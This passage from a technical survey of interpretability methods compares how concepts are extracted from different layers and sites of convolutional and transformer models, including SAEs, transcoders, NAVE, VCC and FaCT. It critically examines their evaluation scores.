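| Chose the sub-concept as the better fit | 76.1% | 75.0% |

The improvement in the first study is small and statistically significant only for laypeople. The second study shows a much clearer preference for sub-concepts (p < 0.001 in both groups), but its task favours them. A sub-concept is a narrower group that already contains crops similar to the one on display, so it should usually look like the better fit.

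Neither study isolates the effect of depth. A sub-concept comes from an earlier layer than its parent, but also from a smaller set of images and a second round of factorisation. Applying NMF again to the same 10% of crops at the late layer might have produced some of the same improvement. The results are modest evidence that recursion makes concepts easier to understand, and weaker evidence that the earlier layer is the reason.

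The participants' judgments also don't measure faithfulness, because people can judge whether crops belong together without knowing anything about the classifier. If a "parachute" concept split neatly into canopies and sky, for example, people would easily find the odd one out even if the later layers didn't use the sky.

### How much information earlier blocks add

An analyst can also combine several layers instead of choosing one. *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) does this with a method called NAVE. It takes the unpooled grids from several blocks, enlarges the coarser ones to match the finest, and rescales each so that no block dominates. It then concatenates the vectors at each position and clusters the results with K-means. Assigning each position to one cluster gives a map of image regions that the network represents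 in a similar way.

The experiments compared maps from the last block of a ResNet with maps that added one or two earlier blocks. The two classification tasks below used a separate random forest classifier, trained only on the share of the image that each cluster covered. The location score is the percentage of cases in which the best-fitting region sufficiently overlapped an object, and the segmentation score is the percentage of pixels labeled correctly.

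| Blocks used | Bird species | Ten object types | Locating objects | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 61.6 | 88.7 | 59.7 | 76.3 |
| Last two | 66.0 | 89.5 | 63.5 | 81.0 |
| Last three | 54.6 | 86.2 | 60.5 | 93.5 |

On three of the four tasks, adding one earlier block helped and adding a second made results worse. The exception is segmentation, where the test assigned each region the label that fitted it best. This favours maps with many small regions, and earlier blocks produce such maps. For a ResNet50, Boubekki and colleagues recommend the last two blocks.

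The ResNet50's accuracy on the birds was 56.8%, nine points lower than the random forest's with clusters from two blocks. The random forest must have drawn on information that the network's head used poorly or not at all. NAVE doesn't use the head, so its maps would stay the same if someone retrained the head for a different task.

It can still expose problems in what a network has learned. Boubekki and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays after adding a small black box to every healthy image. When a test image contained the box, one cluster spread over an area far larger than the box, while the lungs largely kept their own clusters. This strongly suggests that the network had learned to rely on the box, though confirming it would require testing its predictions.

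### Tracing concepts through the layers

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, by Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, measures how much concepts in earlier layers contribute to concepts in later ones. CRAFT's recursion doesn't measure how much a sub-concept contributes to its parent, and NAVE doesn't measure contributions at all. VCC first divides each image into regions by clustering its activations at the deepest chosen layer. It then splits each region further using the chosen layer before that, and so on towards the input. At each layer, it cuts out the regions, passes them through the network separately, and groups their activations into concepts with K-means.

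The links extend TCAV to pairs of concepts. As in TCAV, the method computes a concept vector for a concept in an earlier layer, using that concept's regions as the examples. For each region of a concept in a later layer, it then checks whether a small step along the earlier vector would bring the region's later activation closer to the later concept's centre. The strength of the link is the fraction of these regions whose activation would move closer.

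For the class "tow truck" in VGG16, a middle-layer concept of wheels on a road was linked to separate concepts for wheels and asphalt one layer earlier. By the final layer, only two concepts remained, one for tow trucks and one for their surroundings, including roads, trees and people. Kowal and colleagues analysed every layer of three networks for ten classes and found that the number of concepts peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through, then fell to about two at the end, typically foreground and background.

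The count depends on the method as well as the network, so it may not be direct evidence of merging. The technique that chose the number of regions can't return fewer than two, so some of the foreground–background split may come from the procedure. Other methods find more concepts near the output. CRAFT, for example, divided "chain saw" into the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Even Kowal and colleagues' own method separated blue jays from other jays in the last block of GoogLeNet, although both belong to the same class, "jay".

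The links are most useful for locating mistakes. A ResNet50 labelled a tricycle as a rickshaw, and Kowal and colleagues compared each region of the image with the concepts for both classes. The wheels and handlebars were closer to tricycle concepts, but the background and folding hood were closer to rickshaw concepts from the second of the four analysed layers onwards. The error may therefore have begun at that second layer. An analyst who looked only at the penultimate layer might have identified the hood as the problem, but would not have seen at which layer it became evidence for a rickshaw.

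Kowal and colleagues tested their concepts by suppressing one at each of four layers, and accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. This shows that the concept directions matter to the network, though random directions are an easy baseline to beat. The links between concepts count only the sign of each effect, not its size, so a concept that always helps slightly gets a stronger link than one that usually helps a lot. Analysing four layers took 15 minutes on one graphics card, while analysing every layer took 36 hours.

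*FaCT* gets exact contributions by changing the network. It uses a B-cos network, in which each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and multiplies it by a power of the cosine of the angle between the inputs and the weights. There are no constant terms. For any particular input $x$, each layer therefore acts as a matrix, and multiplying these matrices gives

$$f(x) = \tilde{W}(x)\,x,$$

where $\tilde{W}(x)$ depends on the input. FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder at a chosen layer and passes only its reconstruction to the rest of the network. Each logit is then exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, whichever layer they come from, and there is no unexplained remainder.

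In one example, an early concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". Contributions between layers can be calculated the same way, and an early concept for curves contributed 2.9% of a later wheel concept. Because the dictionary covers all classes, it also helps explain errors that involve two of them. When a network mistook basketball for volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both logits. The dictionary also shows that merging is only partial. Even at the last block, some concepts responded to many classes, and in a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) the proportion of such concepts was higher one block earlier.

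Inserting the autoencoder reduced ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%. It also produced more consistent concepts, according to a score that uses a separate vision model to measure how alike the image regions behind a concept are. At the third of four blocks in the DenseNet, FaCT's concepts scored 0.39, compared with 0.11 for the network's individual channels.

FaCT only explains networks built for the purpose, so it can't explain an ordinary ResNet50 that is already in use. Its concept contributions add up to the logit, but they don't necessarily predict what would happen if a concept were absent. Deleting one concept changes the weights on the others because $\tilde{W}(x)$ depends on the input, so deleting the yellow concept could lower the school bus logit by much more or less than 4.3%.

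### What it costs to go earlier

A concept's importance is harder to estimate at earlier layers, where gradients are noisier and the optimality theorems no longer apply. In the deletion tests in *FaCT*, exact contributions beat gradients and Sobol indices by more at earlier layers, so the usual scores seem to miss more there. Sobol indices also require a lot of computation when the dictionary is large. Even a reduced version needed more than 32,000 passes through the rest of the network for each image.

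Explanations are also longer at earlier layers, where FaCT needed more active concepts per image to reach the same accuracy. Each concept also tends to be more local and harder to name. In the VGG16 analysis, the first layers yielded oriented patterns and the colour brown, which are hard to relate to tow trucks without following the links to later layers. In *Decompose the Model*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) traced concepts through a ResNet50 and found one in the middle of the network that helped to identify a foxhound. The image that matched it best showed a folded arm, and they settled on the name "rounded cone".

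Maps of where a concept occurs can make early-layer concepts easier to interpret. *FaCT* reports that, in a study with 38 volunteers, adding these maps raised interpretability ratings for early concepts by about half a point on a five-point scale. However, the analysis focuses on concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without the maps. Concepts chosen for their low scores would tend to score higher in a second rating anyway, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

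Even at the same layer, more faithful concepts can be harder to understand. Kim, Han and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with a form of clustering at successive blocks of the ResNet50. The autoencoders did worst in the early blocks but had the best insertion scores in the last stage, meaning that restoring their top concepts recovered the prediction fastest. Yet for a picture of a grasshopper, the researchers found the autoencoder's leading concepts more ambiguous than those from clustering. This is their judgement about one image, but it shows the risk of switching to another layer or method whenever a concept looks unclear, because the network may be using that concept.

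## Residual stream, attention output or MLP output: choosing a site in a transformer

In a convolutional network, choosing a block mostly determines where the activations come from. In a transformer block, there is also a choice between the residual stream, which is a running total, and the output that a single attention or MLP component adds to it. Dictionaries from two sites in the same block can describe the same concept quite differently and both be correct.

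### One concept with three sources

Suppose that a direction in the residual stream of a biography classifier represents "legal vocabulary". At a certain token, the embedding adds 0.5 along this direction, MLP 3 adds 2.0 and MLP 7 adds 1.0. Nothing else adds to it, and the model doesn't rescale the stream between blocks.

The stream after block 7 then contains 3.5 of the concept, while MLP 7's output contains 1.0. Later blocks receive the 3.5, but a dictionary for the stream can't show that most of it came from MLP 3, because the coefficient would be the same if the embedding had supplied all of it. A dictionary for MLP 7's output isolates the 1.0 that MLP 7 added, but can't show that the concept was already in the stream.

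Ablation at each site also answers a different question:

| Where we set the concept to zero | Left in the stream after block 7 | What the change in the output measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stream after block 7 | 0 | How much later blocks depend on the concept, whatever its source |
| MLP 7's output | 2.5 | How much MLP 7's addition matters on top of the rest |
| MLP 3's output, holding MLP 7's output fixed | 1.5 | The direct effect of MLP 3's addition |
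| MLP 3's output, letting MLP 7 respond | 0.5 | The total effect of MLP 3's addition |

The last row is for the case where MLP 7 adds the concept only if MLP 3 has already added it. If MLP 7 computed it independently, 1.5 would remain.

Now suppose the classifier predicts "attorney" whenever the stream contains more than 2 units of the concept. Removing the concept from the stream changes the prediction, but removing it from MLP 7's output leaves 2.5 units in the stream, so the prediction stays the same. An analyst who tested only MLP 7 could easily conclude that the classifier does not use legal vocabulary.

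### Where a concept is readable and where the model computes it

Researchers often look for a concept with a probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations at one layer. In the legal example, a probe would probably work best after block 7, where the concept is strongest, although MLP 3 contributed most of the signal.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google with 26 layers, comes to represent toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. They trained probes at different layers and picked the layer where the average score of positive examples rises most steeply, as long as accuracy there was close to its peak. The score is the length of the activation along the concept direction. They didn't pick by accuracy alone because a late layer may only be retaining information from many layers earlier.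 In the legal example, using the steepest rise would mean choosing block 3, where the score rises by 2.0, over block 7, where it rises by 1.0. In Gemma, they picked layer 14 for truthfulness, 15 for reasoning, 21 for sentiment and 22 for toxicity, where the probes were 80–90% accurate.

A steep rise is better evidence of computation than high accuracy, but it can still mislead. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) show in *Mechanistic Permutability* that activation vectors in Gemma 2 get longer with depth, and longer vectors tend to have higher scores, which favours late layers. For toxicity, the probe was already accurate at early layers, and two concepts in the first layer carried much of the signal. One responds to slurs and expletives, the other to insults about people's intelligence. Layer 22 may have amplified the toxicity signal, but the model must have first computed it earlier.

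Palit and colleagues also tested whether the model's next word depends on these concepts. When they removed the internal concepts that influenced the toxicity score but not the next word, the score fell from 102.5 to 41.3 and the next word never changed. When they removed those that influenced only the next word, the word changed every time and the score stayed at 101.8. Removing a third set, which influenced both, lowered the score by 66 and changed the next word in 38% of cases. Some of the separation between the first two sets follows from how they were chosen, but the result still shows that a model can build up a concept at a site without using it for its immediate output.

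If SAEs are available for several sites, comparing their concept vectors gives a rough idea of where a concept came from. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, took each concept vector $f$ from the residual stream after a block and looked for its closest match in three other dictionaries, one for the stream before the block, one for the MLP output and one for the attention output:

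$$s^{(P)} = \max_k\ f \cdot d_k^{(P)}$$

Here $d_k^{(P)}$ is the $k$-th concept vector at site $P$, and all vectors have length 1. If a concept matches only the earlier stream, the block has probably just carried it forward. If it matches only a component's output, that component has probably created it. If it matches both, the block has probably modified an existing concept.

In Gemma 2 2B, the origin of many concepts was unclear up to about layer 5. The share of carried-over concepts rose from layer 16, and fewer concepts came from MLPs after layer 18. Laptev and colleagues checked the matches by removing the closest earlier concept from the activations. Removing it switched off the later concept more reliably than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. However, the matching compares only directions, not amounts, so the legal concept would match MLP 7's output equally well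 if MLP 7 had added 0.01 instead of 1.0.

*ReSAE* (2026) describes a method for keeping carried-over information out of the dictionary. The analyst fits a linear map that predicts the stream at a later layer from the stream at an earlier one, subtracts the prediction, and trains an SAE on the remainder. Each dictionary is meant to contain only what is new at its layer, but "new" here means "not linearly predictable". If MLP 7 always added 40% of whatever legal vocabulary was already present, the map would predict the full 3.5 from the earlier 2.5. The remainder would then contain none of the concept, and the dictionary would miss MLP 7's real contribution.

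### Why recovery scores are not comparable across sites

A dictionary's recovery score is the share of the accuracy lost to ablation that the rebuilt activations restore. Ablating different sites lowers accuracy by very different amounts, so training a dictionary at each site and keeping the one with the highest score may not be a good way to choose.

In the earlier example of a recovery score, mean ablation reduced accuracy from 92% to 25%, which is plausible when ablating the residual stream at every token. Mean-ablating a single MLP output might reduce accuracy only to 90%, because the stream still carries everything else, and this would leave just two percentage points to recover.

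| Site | Original | Ablated | Rebuilt | Recovery | Accuracy lost by using the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 92% | 25% | 85% | 0.90 | 7 points |
| MLP output, dictionary A | 92% | 90% | 91.8% | 0.90 | 0.2 points |
| MLP output, dictionary B | 92% | 90% | 91% | 0.50 | 1 point |

Dictionary A and the stream dictionary have the same score, although one does 35 times as much damage as the other. Dictionary B has a much worse score than the stream dictionary but does less damage. These results don't make the MLP output a better site, because replacing it with its average, which explains nothing, lowers performance by only two points.

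The MLP scores are also noisy. On 1,000 test texts, the two recoverable percentage points correspond to 20 texts, so two more or two fewer correct predictions change the score by 0.1. The same difference changes the stream score by 0.003. Reporting the original, ablated and rebuilt accuracies is therefore safer than reporting the ratio alone.

Reconstruction error has a similar problem, because it can be low for the stream even when the dictionary captures nothing of what the latest block added. Suppose a dictionary for the stream after block 7 captures what the embedding and MLP 3 contribute to the legal concept but misses MLP 7's contribution, which is 1.0 out of 3.5. Its error along this direction is only about 8% of the squared length. A dictionary for MLP 7's output that missed the same 1.0 would have an error of 100% along the direction.

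*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that the ranking of sites can depend on the measure. On Qwen3-4B, a language model from Alibaba, SAEs explained a large share of the variance in the residual stream and attention outputs, but notably less in the MLP outputs of intermediate layers. However, the model still predicted text better with reconstructed MLP outputs or residual stream activations than with reconstructed attention outputs. The paper suggests that attention captures relations between tokens that are harder to recover. That may be true, but the change in prediction quality also depends on how much the model's predictions depend on each component.

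### The case for the residual stream

The strongest reason to use the residual stream at every token is that a concept's effect on the output then includes every later use of that concept. The stream is also the natural choice for finding out what information is available to the rest of the network.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses these advantages to explain image classifiers from input to output. The method trains an SAE on the stream at each layer, then estimates how strongly each concept influences concepts in the next layer. Starting from the class score, it works backwards and keeps the most influential concepts at each layer to form a circuit, a small network of linked concepts. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit contained green in layers 0 to 5, round shapes in layer 6, round fruit in layer 8 and a concept specific to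 Granny Smiths from layer 9.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers set every concept outside the circuit to a typical value and calculated how much of the class score remained, on a scale similar to that of a recovery score. They averaged the results over circuits of different sizes for 1,500 ImageNet images.

| Circuit | Supervised vision transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
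| Simple selection of concepts | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Full method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

DINOv2 is a vision model that learned from images without labels. The full method does very well, but the site explains only part of its success. The methods in the last two rows use the same SAEs at the same site and differ only in how they choose concepts and correct noisy gradients, yet their scores are about 30 points apart. A difference of that size between two papers that use different sites would therefore be weak evidence about the sites. The graph also includes the SAEs' reconstruction errors, so some of the influence may pass through these errors, which have no label.

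Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, and the circuit for one such image contained a graffiti concept that fed into "freight car". The researchers used the circuits to find misleading concepts like this in seven classes, then removed them. The model's score for telling images of the real object from images that showed only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, while its accuracy on ImageNet barely changed (84.9% to 84.8%).

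The method can't show how the model combined green and round into "Granny Smith" by layer 9. Attention may have brought the two together from different patches, or an MLP may have combined them within one patch. According to the paper, the method captures the roles of attention and MLPs only indirectly.

### The case for attention outputs

Attention moves information between tokens, so a concept in its output can show what a token has taken from its context. A dictionary learned from the residual stream would mix this information with what the token already contained.

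Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether an SAE's concepts distinguish between the meanings of a word. They collected 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs, as with "space" in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth", and different meanings in the other half, as when one of the sentences is about outer space. For each pair, they checked whether the SAE's strongest concept at that word was the same in both sentences. It should be the same if the meaning is the same, and different if not.

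Minegishi and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with identical settings on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output of layer 4 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They then compared the concepts each SAE found for pairs of uses of the same word. The residual stream and the MLP output had higher F1 scores, which are high when an SAE finds the same concept for both uses when, and only when, the meaning is the same. The attention output had markedly higher specificity, which is the share of pairs with different meanings for which the SAE found different concepts. The researchers conclude that attention helps to distinguish the meanings.

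The conclusion is plausible because GPT-2 can distinguish the meanings only by using the surrounding words. But the specificity result is weak evidence for it. As the researchers warn, an SAE whose strongest concept was random would have nearly perfect specificity, because it would almost never repeat a concept. We would expect high specificity and a low F1 score if the strongest concept in the attention output changed from sentence to sentence regardless of the word's meaning. The comparison also covers only one layer and ignores all but the strongest concept.

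Attention output is also hard to interpret because an attention component's heads, each of which draws on other tokens in its own way, can build one concept together. An SAE trained on their combined output can find such a concept but doesn't show how the heads produced it. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces each attention component with thousands of simpler heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Together, these heads learn to predict the component's output from its input, and each can add to the residual stream along only one direction. About a quarter of the learned heads corresponded to work that the original model spreads across several heads.

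Because each learned head records which tokens it drew on, the analyst can trace a concept back to particular words. When Llama-3.1-8B processed "36+62=", three heads moved information about the first number to the end of the sequence. One was active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for final digits 4 to 6, and one for final digits 6 to 8. Only 36 fits all three. He and colleagues also tested how well a language model could describe learned heads and ordinary SAE concepts from the same outputs of a smaller model, Pythia-160M. In 24 comparisons across the layers, the heads scored significantly higher in six and lower in three, with no clear difference in 15. The advantage of learned heads is therefore that they make concepts easier to trace, rather than easier to label.

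### The case for MLP outputs, and for transcoders

An SAE trained on an MLP output describes what the MLP adds but not how the MLP computes it, because the SAE never receives the MLP's input. A transcoder does. It has the same structure as an SAE but learns to predict the MLP's output $y$ from its input $x$:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

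Each concept now has two vectors. Its row of $W_{\text{in}}$ describes which inputs activate it, and its column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream. This lets the analyst follow a concept through the MLP.

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) compared the two on several language models. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to the prediction. To measure interpretability, they had one language model write a description of each concept, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in new texts activated it. Guessing would score 50%. They also measured how much the original model's prediction loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the MLP output. The table shows the results with 32 active concepts per token.

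| Model | Interpretability: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | Rise in loss: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 78.4% | – | 89.5% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | – | 85.7% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | – | 84.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

Transcoder concepts were consistently easier to describe. The advantage in loss came from the skip connection; without it, the transcoder did slightly worse than the SAE. This makes the result weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the skip connection is a dense linear map that contains no concepts and lowers the loss without explaining anything.

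Other comparisons of how well the two methods reproduce MLP outputs have had mixed results. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained both on the image generator FLUX.1 and found transcoders comparable or modestly better in all six configurations. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that published comparisons give different rankings.

These studies can't show whether either method finds the right concepts, because nobody knows what the right ones are. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided this problem by training a small language model with known concepts on children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 hidden units but keeps only the eight most active at each token, so the MLP output is a sum of eight known vectors. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, with the correct dictionary size and number of active concepts,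 then found the learned vector most similar to each true one.

The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, compared with about 0.24 for random vectors in this 256-dimensional space. The transcoder's reconstruction error was also much lower (0.01 compared with 0.038). The transcoder likely did better because many different sets of eight vectors have almost the same sum, and the MLP's input helps determine which set the model used. But 0.709 is still well short of a perfect match, even though the conditions were more favourable than any ordinary model would provide.

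Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, are more sceptical, although Shabalin had co-written the 2025 study. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many concepts were close copies of single hidden units, or neurons, in the MLP. In late layers, these copies accounted for more than half of all concept activity in typical cases. The remaining concepts were less trustworthy in two ways:

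- **They varied between training runs.** In a transcoder with about 32,000 concepts, roughly 9,800 reappeared when the researchers trained it again from a different starting point, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. With a million concepts, only 22,000 reappeared.
- **They didn't match the MLP's computation.** The researchers compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder on one Gemma model, about the same for the neuron copies alone, and only 0.05 for everything else.

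They also tried using the neurons directly, keeping the strongest few dozen at each token and training a linear correction for the output. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although its reconstruction error was higher. So some of what a transcoder reconstructs seems not to affect the model's behaviour.

Transcoders did find concepts that the neurons lacked. For specific two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder concept really responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. But it isn't clear that the MLP itself treats these phrases as units. An analyst who wants concepts that are easy to name therefore has good reason to prefer a transcoder, but should compare it with the neurons first if the goal is to learn what the MLP computes.

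### Do neighbouring layers repeat each other?

Paulo and colleagues give another reason to choose MLPs over the residual stream. They say SAEs on neighbouring layers of the stream learn very similar concepts, which wastes computation, while SAEs on neighbouring MLPs learn disjoint sets of concepts. They therefore recommend transcoders to anyone who plans to cover several layers.

They credit this finding to Balagansky and colleagues, whose results support it only in part. Balagansky and colleagues matched SAE concepts between successive layers of Gemma 2 and had a language model compare the descriptions of each pair. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the first layers, and the proportion began to rise only after layer 10. The matching method may have failed in the early layers, since the SAEs there differed a lot in how many concepts they used at once. Still, the evidence for near-duplicates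 is limited to later layers. The experiments also compared the model's hidden states, so they provide little evidence about neighbouring MLPs.

It makes sense that MLP outputs would overlap less, because nothing carries over automatically from one to the next. Two MLPs can still add the same concept, as MLP 3 and MLP 7 did in the legal example.

### What transcoders leave out

A transcoder covers only what an MLP adds. In the legal example, a transcoder for MLP 7 accounts for 1.0 of the 3.5 in the stream. Paulo and colleagues point out that adding the identity map to the skip connection turns a skip transcoder into one for the whole stream. But the other 2.5 then passes through the skip connection, where no concept describes it. Paulo and colleagues also couldn't apply standard tests that try to erase a concept from the model, because those tests need a dictionary that contains all the information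 at a token. This is a serious limitation for an analyst who wants, for example, to remove gender from a biography classifier.

One extension covers all the MLPs together. A cross-layer transcoder takes concepts from the stream at each layer and lets each concept contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'}\,z_\ell + b_{\ell'}$$

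Here $z_\ell$ holds the concept coefficients at layer $\ell$, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'}$ determines what they add at layer $\ell'$. A single legal concept at layer 3 could then explain both the 2.0 from MLP 3 and the 1.0 from MLP 7, whereas separate transcoders would each need their own version of it. Palit and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders for this reason. But the shorter explanation may be wrong. If MLP 7 computed the concept independently, the cross-layer link would describe a dependence that doesn't exist in the model. In two such transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a concept relied on its links to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They treat this as preliminary evidence that the links are unfaithful.

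*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) reports that, in vision transformers, circuits built from cross-layer transcoders outperform circuits built from SAEs with the same dictionary size and sparsity. The comparison used 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For CLIP, the transcoder circuits were 24.4% better on faithfulness, which measures how much of the model's behaviour the circuit preserves by itself, and 22.1% better on completeness, which measures how much behaviour is lost without the circuit. They also did better on DINO and on a supervised vision transformer.

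Both measures compare the circuit with a version of the model in which every concept is ablated, so they have the same weakness as recovery scores. Ablating every concept in a cross-layer transcoder holds the MLP outputs constant, but the embedding and attention still carry information forward. If the SAEs were on the residual stream, ablating all their concepts would block nearly everything. The two percentages would then have different baselines, which could account for part of the 24.4%.

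A second test by Chen and colleagues is easier to interpret because they report plain accuracy. They used a classifier that had learned to associate waterbirds with water and landbirds with land, and tried to remove its reliance on the background. For each method, they ablated the concepts that appeared in the circuit for only one of the two backgrounds.

| Concepts removed | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land |
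|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 98% |
| SAE | 53% | 99% |
| SAE, BatchTopK version | 56% | 97% |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 71% | 95% |
| Random active concepts | 22% | 100% |

The improvement for waterbirds on land is large, and performance on landbirds drops by only three points. This result comes from a single dataset, but it suggests that the transcoder separated the background from the bird better than the SAEs did.

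The cross-layer links may not be the cause. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) replaced the MLPs in a vision transformer with either cross-layer or ordinary transcoders and found very similar classification results. Both kinds stayed close to the original model when they replaced only late layers, but got worse when they replaced all layers at all tokens.

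Neither kind of transcoder has concepts for attention, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. This matters most in vision transformers whose head takes only the classification token. That token gets all its information about the image through attention, so a transcoder can show what the MLPs did with the information but not how it reached the token.

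## Extracting concepts from transformer text classifiers

A transformer computes a vector for every token at every layer, but a text classifier's answer usually comes directly from one of the final layer's vectors. An analyst therefore has to choose a token as well as a layer. The choice also depends on whether the model has a classification head or outputs its answer as a word, and on whether each concept should describe a word, a sentence or a whole text.

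### Which token to read

Concept extraction usually uses the activation at the token from which the model predicts, such as the classification token in BERT or the token just before the label in a decoder. Each text then gives one row of the activation matrix.

Extracting concepts from a token that is the same in every text limits which layers are worth trying. At the embedding layer, the classification token has the same vector for a positive review and a negative one. Concepts extracted from it cannot distinguish the two texts until attention has brought in information from the other words. The same is true of the final token in a decoder whose prompt always ends with the same line break. Comparing layers at such a token therefore mixes up what the network has computed by each layer with how much of it has reached the token.

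Using every token avoids this problem and shows where in the text a concept occurs. But near the output, most tokens no longer affect the prediction, so removing a concept from them may not change it. This happened with the vision transformer's image patches in the LAD experiments.

A third option is to average the token representations. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* when they test concepts in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, which have no classification token. Averaging dilutes concepts that appear at only a few tokens. If a concept has a strength of 5 at two tokens of a 100-token review and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.1, the same as if it had a strength of 0.1 at every token. These decoders also don't predict from the average, so a concept that stands out in it may have little effect on the answer.

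### A head or a label word

Fine-tuning usually adds a classification head with one logit per class, but a decoder can instead generate the label as text. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, number the classes in the prompt so the model can answer with a single token, such as "1" for sports. The matrix that maps the last activation to vocabulary logits then serves as the classification head, and the analyst needs only its rows for the label tokens.

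They fine-tuned five models this way or with an ordinary head. For two more, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they used soft prompt tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and trains only a short sequence of vectors placed before the text. Twenty concepts from independent component analysis (ICA) preserved 99.5% of the predictions of GPT-J, a fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters, but only 96.7% for Mistral and 93.6% for Llama. A plain SAE showed the same pattern (94.5%, 91.3% and 88.9%). GPT-J is nearly as large as the other two, so size probably isn't the main reason. A model that hasn't been fine-tuned for the task presumably keeps more unrelated information in its activations, and 20 concepts may be too few to cover it.

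Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, found something similar when they clustered last-layer activations from film reviews. They measured the share of clusters in which more than 90% of the tokens came from reviews of one class. This share was 78% for BERT, 95% for RoBERTa and 94% for XLM-RoBERTa, which were all fine-tuned, and 67% for Llama 2, which was only prompted. The models differ in other ways too, but it makes sense that fine-tuning would group last-layer activations by class.

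### Words, sentences or whole texts

For *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan and colleagues considered three units of text. Whole texts capture the overall mood, while sentences and clauses give narrower concepts. They ruled out one- or two-word units as too unfocused in meaning to explain anything. When they used sentences, they required at least six words because the beer reviews in one dataset contain many very short descriptions.

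Splitting texts into sentences is like cropping photographs, but harder to justify, because a classifier fine-tuned on full reviews may never have received a sentence on its own as input. Its activations for isolated sentences could differ from its activations for sentences within a review.

If each row describes a whole text, the analyst needs a separate step to find the words behind a concept. COCKATIEL uses occlusion. It removes word $j$, runs the text through the network again, and measures how far the coefficient of concept $k$ falls:

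$$\phi_{kj} = u_k(x) - u_k(x_{-j})$$

Le Bail and colleagues use integrated gradients for the same purpose. In one example, their Pythia-1B classifier labelled a report on Lithuania's Olympic basketball win over the United States as world news. Two of the three active concepts were associated with sport. The third was associated with world news and responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", a news agency's tag. A label for the whole concept would probably not have revealed this response to the tag, because "world events" sounds like a sensible thing for a news classifier to detect.

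### NMF just before the final linear map

COCKATIEL adapts CRAFT to text. It takes the texts or sentences that the model assigns to one class, factorises their activations with NMF, and ranks the resulting concepts by total Sobol index. NMF needs non-negative activations, which RoBERTa doesn't normally produce. To make them non-negative, Jourdan and colleagues added a ReLU after the fully connected layer that processes the classification token before the final linear map, and fine-tuned the model. The explanation therefore describes the modified classifier, and anyone already using a RoBERTa classifier would have to make the same change before applying the method.

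Jourdan and colleagues use the last layer because a method that starts after all the attention components can avoid the dispute over whether attention weights explain anything. This practical reason is not evidence that the last layer contains the best concepts. They chose the layer in advance and did not compare it with others.

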